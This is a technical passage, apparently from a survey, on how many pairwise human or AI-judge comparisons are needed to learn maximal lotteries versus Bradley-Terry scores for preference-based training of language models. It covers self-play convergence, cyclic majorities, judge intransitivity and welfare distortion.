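The regret argument applies to the average of all the mixtures a copy has played, and the last mixture can be much worse. In the cycle with win rates of 60%, 70% and 70%, suppose both copies favour response 1. Response 3 beats response 1, so both copies shift towards response 3. They then shift towards response 2, which beats response 3, and later back to response 1, which beats response 2. The current mixtures can keep cycling while their averages approach weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 on responses 1, 2 and 3. A developer who stops when a copy has nearly all its weight on response 3 gets a mixture that loses to response 2 almost 70% of the time.

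Averaging is easy when the mixture is a list of K probabilities. It is harder when the mixture is a neural network, because averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't generally average their outputs. The alternative is to store many versions of the network and draw one at random. This matters for self-play training of language models and for anyone who serves the current mixture to users during the run.

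Researchers call convergence of the current strategy last-iterate convergence. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) study it in *The Harder Path* for uncoupled players, who neither communicate nor observe each other's actions. These players' average strategies reach an exploitability of order n^(−1/2). They show that the current strategies can converge no faster than n^(−1/3) in expectation, or n^(−1/4) if the guarantee has to hold with high probability. Halving the exploitability therefore takes four times as many comparisons for the average strategy, but at least eight times as many for the current strategy in expectation and at least sixteen times as many with high probability.

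Part of the difficulty is that an uncoupled player cannot tell whether it won because its response was good or because the opponent happened to draw a weak one. Its old win rates also go out of date when the opponent's mixture changes. The player must explore to learn more, but exploring makes its current strategy worse, and a last-iterate guarantee does not allow good rounds to offset bad ones in an average.

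These limits don't apply to a developer who runs both copies. The developer chose both responses shown to the judge, so each of the judge's answers can go into an estimate of P(i,j) that stays valid whatever the copies do next. Sparring discards this information because it uses ordinary bandit algorithms, which the problem doesn't require. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions*, make this point about preference learning and prove that observing the opponent's actions restores the n^(−1/2) rate for the current strategy, with high probability.

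Their algorithm works in periods. In the implementation that Abe and colleagues tested, each period is twice as long as the one before. At the end of a period, the algorithm estimates the payoff matrix from that period's answers and solves the estimated game, with an added penalty that keeps every probability above zero. The players use the solution throughout the next period. The penalty shrinks as data accumulate, so the algorithm explores less and less.

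*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) reports the first high-probability guarantee for the current strategy with optimal dependence on both the number of actions and the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors. When both actions are observed, K/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, are therefore enough for the final mixture as well as the average.

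Abe and colleagues study a simpler method for a developer who controls both sides. It draws a payoff matrix that is plausible given the data so far, plays an equilibrium of that matrix, and updates the entry it observed. Over 100,000 observations, its average cumulative gap was smaller than those of both the algorithm of Hait and colleagues and one based on confidence bounds. This held on all six types of game they tried, including random games with 25 and 50 actions. A variant that always acted on its current estimates was much less reliable, apparently because it sometimes settled on a wrong early estimate.

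These simulations understate how many comparisons the method would need with human judges. The simulated noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 on payoffs between −1 and 1. A single human answer on that scale is either −1 or 1, with a standard deviation near 1 when the two responses are almost evenly matched, so the same precision would take about 25 times as many observations. The theoretical guarantee also requires Gaussian noise and a unique equilibrium.

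### Policies that depend on the prompt

The best response depends on the prompt, so Dudík and colleagues also apply sparring to policies. Each policy in a finite set Π selects one of K candidate responses for each prompt.

Exp4.P keeps one weight for each policy. When a prompt arrives, the weights set the copy's probability of drawing each candidate response, and the judge's answer counts for every policy that would have selected the drawn response. The regret is of order √(Kn ln(|Π|/δ)), so the number of comparisons is of order K ln(|Π|/δ)/ε². With ten candidates per prompt and a million policies, the same constants as before give about 2.5 million comparisons for an exploitability of 0.05. Treating each policy as a separate response would give about 250 billion. Multiplying the number of policies by a million would raise the number of comparisons only from about 2.5 million to about 4.5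 million.

The number of comparisons still grows in proportion to K, so the method needs a short list of candidate responses for each prompt and could not treat every possible text as an option. Time and memory also grow in proportion to the number of policies, even though the number of comparisons doesn't. Dudík and colleagues offer two algorithms that avoid this by using an ordinary classification method to search over policies, but both collect their answers by uniform sampling, so the number of comparisons again grows with K².

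Saha and Krishnamurthy remove the computational obstacle by assuming that the true preference function belongs to a class F specified by the developer. Each function in F predicts the margin between any two responses to any prompt. Their algorithm then needs only a regression method for F and has regret of order √(Kn ln|F|). This bound is smaller when F rules out more preference functions. For a single prompt and an unrestricted preference matrix, ln|F| is about K², and the bound corresponds to K³/ε² comparisons, which is worse than random sampling. Saha and Krishnamurthy also give evidence that the usual proof techniques cannot yield an equally efficient algorithm without the assumption about F.

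### Fresh answers in every round

Sparring needs judges available throughout the run, because each pair depends on the answers before it. Extra annotators cannot speed it up as they could with a list of random pairs, because it waits for one answer at a time. At ten seconds per answer, 12 million rounds would take almost four years. The doubling periods remove most of this delay, since the developer can draw all the pairs for a period in advance and send them out together. About two dozen batches would cover 12 million comparisons.

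When both copies draw the same response, a coin toss can replace the judge's answer. This happens in about 36% of rounds if both mixtures are close to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and eventually in nearly all rounds if there is a Condorcet winner. If each option is a language model, two texts from the same model usually differ, so a coin toss can replace the judge only if the models' overall win rates are all that matter.

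The answers are also less reusable than a table of all pairs. If someone proposes another response after the run, the developer has no data on it. Checking whether it beats the finished mixture takes about 1,100 comparisons, however large K is, if the test must tell a 55% win rate from 50%. But if the new response does win, the mixture has to change, and the developer needs new answers to find out how.

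## Recovering the mixture itself when majorities are narrow

The comparison counts in the last two sections are for finding a lottery with low exploitability. Estimating the probabilities of the maximal lottery itself, for instance to publish them or to identify which responses are in its support, is harder, and much harder when majorities are narrow. A cycle of three responses is the simplest case because its lottery has a short formula.

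### The formula for three responses

Suppose response 1 beats response 2 by a margin a > 0, response 2 beats response 3 by a margin b > 0, and response 3 beats response 1 by a margin c > 0. The maximal lottery must include all three responses. A mixture of responses 1 and 2 loses to response 1, because it ties when it draws response 1 and loses on average when it draws response 2. Mixtures of any other two responses lose in the same way, and each response alone loses to one of the others.

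The lottery must also tie with each of the three. Its expected margin against each response is at least zero. Its expected margin against itself is a weighted average of these three numbers, and that average is exactly zero, so none of them can be positive. The three ties are

a p₂ = c p₃ (against response 1),

b p₃ = a p₁ (against response 2),

c p₁ = b p₂ (against response 3).

The solution is p₁ : p₂ : p₃ = b : c : a. Each response's probability is the margin between the other two, divided by the sum of all three margins.

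If all three win rates are 51%, every margin is 0.02 and each response gets one third of the probability. If response 1's win rate against response 2 rises one point to 52%, that margin doubles. Response 3 then gets one half and the other two get one quarter each, even though response 3 took no part in the contest that changed. If that win rate instead falls two points from 51% to 49%, response 2 beats both of the others and gets all the probability.

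The three mixtures hardly differ in performance. The table gives the exploitability of each, in percentage points, under each set of true win rates.

| Probabilities of responses 1, 2 and 3 | All three at 51% | Response 1 beats 2 with 52% | Response 2 beats 1 with 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Only one combination exceeds a percentage point. It pairs the most extreme mixture with the win rates that suit it least.

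### What the weights cost

With 10,000 comparisons of one pair, the difference between 51% and 50% equals two standard errors. This standard is lenient, because a 51% majority still comes out reversed in about 2% of such samples. With three pairs, the chance of at least one reversal is about 7%, and a single reversal puts the whole estimated lottery on one response. Limiting the risk of error to 5% in each direction, as the last section did for the hidden response, takes about 27,000 comparisons per pair.

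Knowing which response wins each pair is not enough to determine the weights. If the margin between responses 1 and 2 changes by a small amount h, the weight of response 3 changes by about (1 − p₃)h/(a + b + c). The denominator is the sum of the margins, so an error in the matrix changes the lottery more when majorities are narrow. In the cycle of 51% majorities, the sum is 0.06, and an error of half a percentage point in one win rate shifts a weight by roughly ten percentage points.

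When all three margins equal m and each pair has t comparisons, the standard error of each weight is about 0.27/(m√t). After 10,000 comparisons of each pair in the 51% cycle, the standard error is 14 percentage points. Reducing it to five points takes about 74,000 comparisons of each pair, or 222,000 in total. With 60% majorities, about 740 comparisons of each pair would be enough.

After 10,000 comparisons of each pair, the same estimate has an average exploitability of only about a quarter of a percentage point. No mixture of these three responses has an exploitability above 0.01, so a developer who knew that all the majorities were this narrow could choose any mixture without collecting comparisons. For a developer who doesn't know this, the earlier worst-case formula shows that about 24,000 comparisons of each pair guarantee an exploitability of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever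 the true win rates are. The number of comparisons needed for accurate weights has no such limit. If the majorities were 50.1% instead of 51%, the 74,000 comparisons would become 7.4 million.

Sufficiently low exploitability does imply accurate weights. In any zero-sum game, the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating is at least the distance to the nearest equilibrium times a positive constant that depends on the game. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025) take this result from earlier work in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*. For a three-way cycle with equal margins m, the exploitability of a mixture is at least m/2 times the share of probability that it puts in the wrong place. With 51% majorities, a developer therefore has to know that the exploitability is below 0.0005 to infer that no more than five percentage points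 of probability are misplaced. If the number of comparisons needed to reach exploitability ε is proportional to 1/ε², this takes 400 times as many comparisons as reaching 0.01.

Two teams that follow the same procedure with different annotators could therefore publish quite different mixtures, with neither noticeably easier to beat than the other. The difference in weights would not be evidence that either team had made a mistake.

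### Faster rates in games with two options

The rate 1/ε² describes the worst case. An instance-dependent bound also uses features of the matrix, such as the sizes of its gaps, and can be much lower when the matrix is easy. For games in which each player has two options, Maiti and colleagues found such bounds for two goals and proved that no algorithm can improve on them by more than logarithmic factors. The easier goal is to find an ε-good pair, which concerns only the payoff. The harder goal is to find an ε-approximate equilibrium, which limits what either player can gain by switching.

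The two goals differ because the error in the payoff depends on the product of both players' errors, while the gain from switching depends on the opponent's error alone. Let D be the sum of the two diagonal payoffs minus the sum of the other two. Suppose the equilibrium is mixed, and the row and column players' probabilities for their first options are off by u and v. The payoff then differs from the value by exactly Duv, with no terms in u or v alone, because neither player can change the payoff against an opponent at equilibrium. After T samples of each entry, u and v are both of order 1/(|D|√T), so the payoff error is of order 1/(|D|T). The gain from switching shrinks only like 1/√T.

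Suppose two players each name one of two options, and the row player scores 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. At equilibrium, both players name each option half the time, and the value of the game is 0.5. If both name the first option 55% of the time instead, the row player's expected score is 0.505, which is close to that value. But the column player, who wants to minimize this score, can cut it to 0.45 by always naming the second option.

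The bounds need two more quantities. Δ is the smallest difference between two payoffs in the same row or column. For each player, take the probability of the option that the player uses less at equilibrium, and let w be the larger of these two probabilities. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and writing the harder bound in terms of w, the numbers of samples are

min{1/ε², max{1/Δ², 1/(ε|D|)}} for an ε-good pair,

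min{1/ε², max{1/Δ², w²/ε²}} for an ε-approximate equilibrium.

In the matching game, D is 2, Δ is 1 and w is 1/2. With ε = 0.01, the formulas give 50 samples for the easier goal and 2,500 for the harder one, and the gap widens as ε falls. The harder goal needs far fewer samples when both players nearly always use one option. Maiti and colleagues give an example whose payoffs, at ε = 0.01, are 1.1 and 1 in the first row and 0 and 1.1 in the second. Each player uses their rarer option about 8% of the time, and both formulas give about 100 samples.

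The 1/Δ² term comes from the comparisons needed to learn which of two nearly equal payoffs is larger, and hence whether the equilibrium is mixed. A reversed 51% majority raises the same problem. The term is capped at 1/ε² because a wrong guess about a very small difference causes an error of less than ε, so the learner can leave that difference unresolved.

These results do not apply directly to maximal lotteries, for two reasons. First, the easier goal takes no data in a preference game, as explained earlier, so only the harder goal remains. Second, a game with two responses has no mixed equilibrium unless they tie exactly. If one beats the other with probability P, then D = 1/2 − P − (1 − P) + 1/2 = 0, whereas a unique mixed equilibrium requires D to be non-zero. Apart from ties, a preference game needs at least three responses to have a mixed equilibrium, which gives each player at least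 three options.

Maiti and colleagues partly generalize this by allowing the row player any number of options while the column player keeps two. At most two rows then have positive probability, and the learner has to identify them. For each other row, the method estimates how far the row's payoff against the column player's equilibrium mixture falls below the value of the game. It stops sampling when the smallest of these shortfalls, suitably rescaled, clearly exceeds the sampling error, and then treats the remaining two-by-two game separately. This takes on the order of 1/Δ_g² samples of each entry, where Δ_g is the smallest rescaled shortfall, provided that no gap between payoffs in the same row or column is smaller than Δ_g. They prove that a number of this order is necessary when there are three rows.

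With more columns, a learner has to find both the size of the support and the right block of the matrix. The formula for the weights then involves determinants, and Maiti and colleagues say that how these determinants behave under small errors is an unsolved part of the problem.

### Finding the support first

Jiang and Zhang (2026) study games of any size in *An LP-Based Approach for Bilinear Saddle Point Problem with Instance-dependent Guarantee*. Their algorithm first looks for the support of one equilibrium, then uses the remaining samples within that support.

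The first stage samples every entry equally often, builds the estimated matrix and solves the usual linear program. It then deletes each response in turn and solves the program again. If the guaranteed payoff stays the same, some equilibrium of the estimated game gives that response zero probability, and the algorithm removes it permanently. If the payoff falls, the algorithm keeps the response. A second pass removes the opponent's options in the same way until both sides have equally many, and checks that the resulting equations have a unique solution. These equations, which generalise the three ties at the start of this section, require the mixture to earn the same payoff against each of the opponent's remaining options and its probabilities to add up to one.

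In the second stage, the algorithm repeatedly draws a random pair from the support, observes one noisy result and solves the equations again. It also tracks how far its past mixtures have missed the required ties, and chooses each new mixture to compensate. It outputs the average of all these mixtures.

For K responses and a support of size s, the number of samples is of order

K²/σ₀² + K²/δ² + s^(15/2)/(σ³ε),

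up to logarithmic factors. The constant δ is the smallest non-zero loss in guaranteed payoff that comes from forbidding some of the options. σ₀ and σ measure how close the relevant systems of equations come to having no unique solution, σ for the support that the algorithm finds and σ₀ for the worst candidate. The large factor K² appears only in the cost of finding the support, and the term that grows with accuracy depends on the support alone. Since maximal lotteries tend to have small supports, this is an attractive division.

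This works poorly when majorities are narrow, however. In the cycle of 51% majorities, a player who may not use response 3 can still guarantee a win rate of 49.67% by mixing the other two suitably. So δ is at most 0.0033 on the scale of win rates, and 1/δ² is at least 90,000. For the same cycle, σ is about 0.035 when payoffs are margins. With ε = 0.01, Jiang and Zhang's formula for the length of the second stage then gives about 250 trillion comparisons. Estimating the three margins directly and dividing, as in the simple formula, gives weights with a standard error of one percentage point after about 5.6 million comparisons. The constants in the proof are surely pessimistic, but the factor 1/σ³ also grows faster as margins shrink than the inverse square of the margin, which determines how many comparisons the direct method needs.

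The ε in this bound also gives a weaker guarantee than a limit on exploitability would. It limits the estimate's bias, which is the distance between a true equilibrium and the average output over many hypothetical runs, but any single run can be far from that average. As an extreme example, suppose a procedure ignores the judges and picks one of three responses uniformly at random. If the responses form a cycle with equal margins, the procedure's average output is exactly the maximal lottery, so it has no bias and needs no comparisons. But each run returns a single response, which has an exploitability of 0.25 if the majorities in the cycle are 75%.

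Low bias would be enough if every user received a response from a fresh, independent run, because win rates average over runs just as they average over draws, but no developer would pay for a new run per user. Jiang and Zhang note that their algorithm has to run several times to produce one mixture that is reliably hard to exploit. If the random error of a run with n samples is of order 1/√n, averaging enough runs to reduce it to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples in total, which is the ordinary rate. This agrees with the lower bound for two-option games, where the harder goal generally requires on the order of 1/ε² samples.

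### When one response beats all the others

If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery is a single response, and recovering the mixture means naming it. Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games*, show that this costs about

Σ 1/Δᵢ²

comparisons up to logarithmic factors, where the sum runs over the winner's rivals and Δᵢ is how far the winner's win rate against rival i exceeds one half. An earlier lower bound has the same form, so the result is close to the best possible. Contests between two losing responses don't enter the sum, however narrow they are.

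If a winner beats each of 99 rivals with 60% of the vote, its gap above 50% is 0.1 in every contest, and the sum of the inverse squared gaps is 9,900. If it beats one of those rivals with only 51%, the sum rises to 19,800, because that contest needs about as many comparisons as the other 98 together. A guarantee that applies the smallest gap to every rival, as the simplest analysis of self-play does, would give about a million.

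The MidSearch algorithm saves comparisons by finding a strong opponent early. It samples a few random contests against each remaining opponent to estimate how well a middling response does, and selects the opponent where it does worst. It then compares every remaining response with this opponent and discards the lower half. The Condorcet winner survives because it wins at least half of its contests against any opponent, while at least half of the remaining responses do clearly worse against this one. MidSearch prunes the list of opponents in a similar way. At the end it checks the candidate, and if the check fails, it starts again, assuming smaller gaps.

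Maiti, Boczar and colleagues tested a pared-down version of MidSearch, not the one covered by the proof, on simulated matrices designed to mislead. The winner beats the runner-up narrowly and every other response 60% of the time, but the runner-up always beats those other responses and so has a higher average win rate. In one test with 32 responses and about 170,000 comparisons, the winner beat the runner-up 55% of the time. Uniform sampling found the winner in 99 of 300 trials, and self-play with Exp3-IX, a standard bandit algorithm, found it in 282. With 128 responses, self-play found it in only 150. MidSearch still found the winner in nearly every trial with 1,024 responses, even when the winner beat the runner-up only 51.25% of the time.

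For a developer who cares only about performance, these failures are less serious than they look. Naming the runner-up gives an exploitability of 0.05 in the first of these tests and 0.0125 in the last. As in the cycle, most of the comparisons go to settling a close contest whose outcome makes little difference to the win rate. The guarantee also assumes that a Condorcet winner exists. On a matrix with a top cycle, the final check has no winner to confirm, so a developer would need a stopping rule and a fallback.

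### Small supports in self-play

Self-play can benefit from a small support without knowing it in advance. Ito and colleagues analyse two copies of Tsallis-INF, a bandit algorithm that performs well both when rewards have fixed averages and when an adversary sets them. For a preference matrix whose lottery has a support of size s, their bound on each copy's expected regret after n comparisons is of order

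√((s − 1)n) + ω log n.

ω is the sum of the inverses of the margins by which the lottery beats each response outside the support. The first term replaces the general bound of order √(Kn). Balsubramani and colleagues proved a related bound of order √(sn) in 2016, but their result required the lottery to be unique and used a more complicated algorithm.

With a hundred responses and a support of three, the leading term of the new bound is about a fifth of the general bound. If it were the only term, the same exploitability would take 25 times fewer comparisons. Because of the second term, however, the new bound becomes smaller than the general one only after about a million comparisons, assuming that the lottery beats each of the other 97 responses 60% of the time and that the hidden constants in the two bounds are equal. With 51% instead of 60%, it takes about a hundred million.

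A second bound from Ito and colleagues is lower for lopsided lotteries as well as for lotteries over few options. Its leading factor is the sum of the square roots of the probabilities, minus one, together with a logarithmic correction. The sum minus one is 0.73 for three equal weights but 0.19 for weights of 98%, 1% and 1%. Rarely used options made the two-option games easier in a similar way. The bound's other term contains the inverse of the constant that links exploitability to distance, so narrow majorities raise this bound too.

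With a Condorcet winner, s is 1 and the square-root term disappears. Regret then grows only with log n, and the exploitability of the average mixture falls like (log n)/n instead of 1/√n. The current mixtures also converge to the winner, whereas self-play doesn't guarantee convergence in a cycle. A developer can identify the winner as the response that the copies have drawn most often, and repeat the run a few times for more confidence. This takes at most about √K times as many comparisons as MidSearch, which reaches the optimum. By the formulas, the excess is greatest when one contest is much closer than the rest. With 256 responses, the predicted worst case is a smallest gap one seventeenth the size of the others, and in simulations the excess peaked at about one twentieth. Below that, the closest contest accounts for most of the comparisons in both methods, and the excess shrinks again.

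## Fitting one score per response instead

Most developers who train language models on comparisons fit a Bradley-Terry score to each response and never estimate a preference matrix. For K responses, this requires learning K numbers instead of K(K − 1)/2, which takes far fewer comparisons. But the scores depend on average win rates, and the response with the highest average can lose a majority vote to another response.

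### What the scores measure

In the Bradley-Terry model, response i has a score rᵢ and beats response j with probability F(rᵢ − rⱼ), where F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A lead of one point gives a win rate of 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The fit chooses the scores that make the observed answers as probable as possible. If every pair comes up equally often, setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives, for each response i,

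Σⱼ F(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σⱼ P̂(i,j),

where both sums run over the other responses. The fitted scores therefore reproduce each response's average win rate exactly, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular opponent.

This equation implies that a response with a higher score always has a higher average win rate, because adding one half to each side, for a response's tie with itself, makes the left side the same increasing function of the score for every response. Social choice theorists call the average win rate the Borda score, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to a 1929 paper on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo.

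### Estimating averages instead of a matrix

A response's average win rate is easy to estimate because every comparison that includes the response counts, whoever the opponent is. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, applied as before, show that all K averages are within ε of the truth with probability 1 − δ once each response has taken part in ln(2K/δ)/(2ε²) comparisons. Each comparison counts for two responses, so the total is

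n = K ln(2K/δ)/(4ε²).

The table compares this with the earlier totals for the maximal lottery, again with ε and δ both at 0.05 and pairs sampled equally often.

| Responses (K) | All average win rates | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 6,000 | 67,500 |
| 100 | about 83,000 | about 12 million |
| 1,000 | about 1.1 million | about 1.7 billion |

The two guarantees are not quite comparable. If each estimated average is within five percentage points of the true one, the response with the highest estimate may still have a true average ten points below the best. Reducing that shortfall to five points multiplies the numbers in the middle column by four, and a large gap remains.

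Self-play also needs on the order of K ln K/ε² comparisons, but it chooses each pair based on earlier answers. When fitting scores, the number of comparisons grows at the same rate using random pairs, which a developer can send out in a single batch.

### When the best average loses to another response

Suppose A beats both B and C with 51% of the vote, and B beats C with 90%.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
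|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| B | 49% | – | 90% | 69.5% |
| C | 49% | 10% | – | 29.5% |

A is the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery always picks A. The Bradley-Terry fit puts B first, with scores of about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.62 for C. These scores imply that B beats A 63% of the time, A beats C 65% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time. The fit gets each response's average win rate right, but its win rate for each pair is wrong by 14 percentage points.

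More data does not remove this error, because the fit is already exact for the quantities it reproduces. More data only makes the developer more confident in the wrong order. With about 80 comparisons spread evenly over the three pairs, B's average is ahead of A's in 95% of samples. The developer needs about 6,800 direct comparisons of A and B for A to come out ahead in 95% of samples, or about 20,000 comparisons in total under uniform sampling.

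The mistake is small in this example, since B's exploitability is only 0.01, but it can be much larger. Suppose there are a hundred responses, A beats each of the others 98% of the time, and B always beats every response except A. B's average is then 99%, so the scores rank B first even though 98% of people prefer A to B.

Consistent voters can produce the same error. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, and three prefer blue to red and red to green. Blue is the first choice of a majority, but red has the higher average win rate, 70% against 60%. If green were not an option, blue would have the higher win rate.

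The result also depends on how often each opponent appears in the data. If a developer draws both members of each pair from the same unequal distribution, the fit ranks responses by an average that gives more weight to common opponents. In the A-B-C example, A comes first only if C makes up less than 2.5% of the responses drawn. Including many paraphrases of one answer raises that answer's share. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but it requires choosing how to measure the similarity of two texts.

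Developers sometimes collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that a Bradley-Terry fit to these labels ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. A Condorcet winner wins all its contests, so it comes first. But this method needs enough votes on every pair to get the majorities right, so it loses the advantage of fewer comparisons that made scores attractive.

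A safeguard that needs fewer comparisons is to fit the scores first and then compare the top response directly with each of the others. For a hundred responses, about 150,000 further comparisons across the 99 contests are enough to bound the top response's exploitability to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. If no other response does well against it, the developer can stop, having used about a fiftieth of the 12 million comparisons in the table. If one does, the scores have failed and the developer needs another method.

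### How often majorities cycle

In the A-B-C example, the fitted scores put the wrong response first, but other scores would agree with every majority. Only a cycle in the majorities makes such scores impossible, and Liu and colleagues prove that cycles become nearly certain as the number of responses grows.

In their model, each labeler ranks all K responses by drawing them one at a time, choosing among those that remain with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. If there are at least three labelers and the weights stay between two fixed positive numbers, the probability that the majorities contain no cycle is at most c₁e^(−c₂K), where the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the number of labelers and the range of the weights.

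A cycle makes the maximal lottery a mixture only if there is also no Condorcet winner. Condorcet winners disappear more slowly as K grows, at the rates given earlier. The explicit upper bound on the probability of a winner is very loose. With three labelers and equal weights, it is still above one at 10²⁶ responses, so it rules nothing out. Liu and colleagues used 100 to 400 responses in their simulations, and no response had more than 1.65 times the weight of another.

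The small number of labelers matters more than these constants. Under this ranking procedure, a labeler puts response i above response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λᵢ and λⱼ are the responses' weights. This is the Bradley-Terry model, with the logarithm of each weight as the score. In an unlimited population of such labelers, majorities would follow the weights and never cycle. Cycles appear when a developer draws a panel of, say, three people, because a few votes then decide each majority. The theorems apply if the developer wants to learn the majority opinion of a fixed panel, but they give no reason to expect cycles in the preferences of a large population.

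A large population can still have cycles if groups within it disagree systematically, as in the three-judge example. How often this happens has to be measured, and most recent measurements are of AI judges.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used two language models as judges to compare models' responses to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard test set. For sets of three models, they counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences were intransitive. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the share was 4.0% when the three models differed clearly in quality and 8.5% when they were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was between 21% and 23% whether or not the three were similar.

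Much of this cycling is probably noise. A judge who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, which is close to GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences changed when the two responses swapped places in the prompt. GPT-4-Turbo was far more consistent, but it still produced some cycles on instructions where the order made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that when responses are similar in quality, the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs.

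Xu and colleagues found no cycle among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, but the win rates did not fit a single scale perfectly. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry model would predict that GPT-4-Turbo also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The observed figure was 72%. The discrepancy is small, and scores would summarise such a matrix of win rates well.

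Both judges are now several generations old. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also reports fewer intransitive triplets for a stronger judge, GPT-4o, than for a weaker one, Llama-3.1-8B. In the same paper, however, asking the judge to reason step by step before comparing two texts made it both more accurate and more intransitive. Xu and colleagues also found more cycles with step-by-step reasoning. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that some cycles in language models' own choices may arise because a model switches between several internally consistent orderings. Its combined choices can then form a cycle, as a group's votes can.

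Cycles are much more common when a few criteria act as voters. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compares language models on MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, using six measures such as accuracy, running time and output length. One model beats another if it is better on at least two of three chosen measures. In 51 of the 57 subjects, at least one set of three measures produces a cycle among three models. The search covers 20 sets of measures and many sets of models, so finding cycles in most subjects is unsurprising. The setup also resembles the small panels of Liu and colleagues, because it has three voters and many alternatives.

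None of these studies measures cycles in human majorities, so there is little evidence on how often people's preferences over language-model responses form cycles. That evidence doesn't support concluding that cycles are almost certain or that developers can ignore them. Small samples would also make cycles look more common than they are, because responses of equal quality appear to cycle in a quarter of cases by chance.

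### What the extra comparisons buy

A maximal lottery can be better than scores even without cycles. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compare the two by users' average welfare. They assume that each user assigns every response a value between 0 and 1, and that a user who values two responses at u and v picks the first with probability F(β(u − v)), where β sets how sharply choices depend on value. A user who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time at β = 5 and 73% of the time at β = 1.

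The distortion of a method is the highest average value that any response offers, divided by the average value of the method's output, in the worst case over all populations and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the welfare that was available. For maximal lotteries, Gölz and colleagues find that the distortion is exactly

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

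which is close to β/2 when β is large. For scores, it is at most D² and, when β is large, at least about β.

| β | Share of the best average welfare guaranteed by a maximal lottery | Share guaranteed by scores, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 85% |
| 5 | 39% | 16% |
| 10 | 20% | 4% |

The right-hand column comes from the upper bound D², so the true guarantee for scores may be higher. The two methods have similar guarantees when choices are noisy, because win rates then vary almost in proportion to differences in value. When choices are sharp, users who slightly prefer a response give nearly the same answers as users who strongly prefer it, so the comparisons lose much of the information about how strong each preference is.

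The proof for maximal lotteries is short. Write U(x) for the average value of response x. Gölz and colleagues show that, for any two responses,

P(x,y) − 1/2 ≤ β × [U(x)/4 − ℓ U(y)], with ℓ = (F(β) − 1/2)/β.

Let y be the response with the highest average value, and average the inequality over x drawn from the maximal lottery. The lottery wins at least half its contests against y, so the left side is at least zero. The lottery's average value is therefore at least 4ℓ times that of y, and 1/(4ℓ) equals D. The top-scored response is guaranteed only a good average against all opponents, not a good result against the best one, so the proof for scores has to use this kind of inequality twice, which produces the square.

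No method can do better than D if each user answers only one comparison. Suppose β = 5 and about 20% of users value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Every contest is then a tie, so no amount of data can identify a, even though its average value is 0.2, about two and a half times that of any other response. With two or more answers per user, a method could in principle detect the minority's pattern, but a maximal lottery uses only the pairwise totals.

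The gap can widen when a developer limits how far training may move a model from its starting point. NLHF, which searches for an equilibrium within this limit, still has distortion D for any starting model, but the distortion of reward-based training can grow exponentially with β.

Take β = 5 and three responses, a, b and c. Suppose 97% of users value a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1, while the other 3% value only b, at 1. If c makes up 99% of the responses drawn for comparison, the scores of a and b depend almost entirely on how they do against c. Response b wins 3.6% of those contests and a wins 3.2%, so b gets the higher score. Suppose also that the starting model hardly ever produces c, and the limit on training keeps it that way. The developer effectively has to choose between a and b, and would pick b based on the scores, although 71% of users prefer a and the average value of a is more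 than six times that of b.

This case requires comparison data very different from what the model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared responses come from the starting model. They also show that the distortion of reward-based training can be unlimited, even for a fixed β, if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

Their bounds on the additional loss from finite data grow at least as fast as K² for both methods. For scores, the earlier count based on average win rates lowers this to K ln K. With a hundred responses and β = 5, the maximal lottery raises the guaranteed share of welfare from at least 16% to 39%, but needs roughly 150 times as many comparisons. These are worst-case figures, and the difference for a typical population could be much smaller.

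### The case for reward models

The main argument for scores is that they are less sensitive to noise. With 6,000 comparisons among ten responses, each pair gets about 133, and the earlier formula guarantees only that the estimated lottery's exploitability is at most 0.17. The same data give every average win rate to within 0.05. If cycles are rare and the Condorcet winner usually has the highest average win rate, a developer with a limited budget may well do better by fitting scores.

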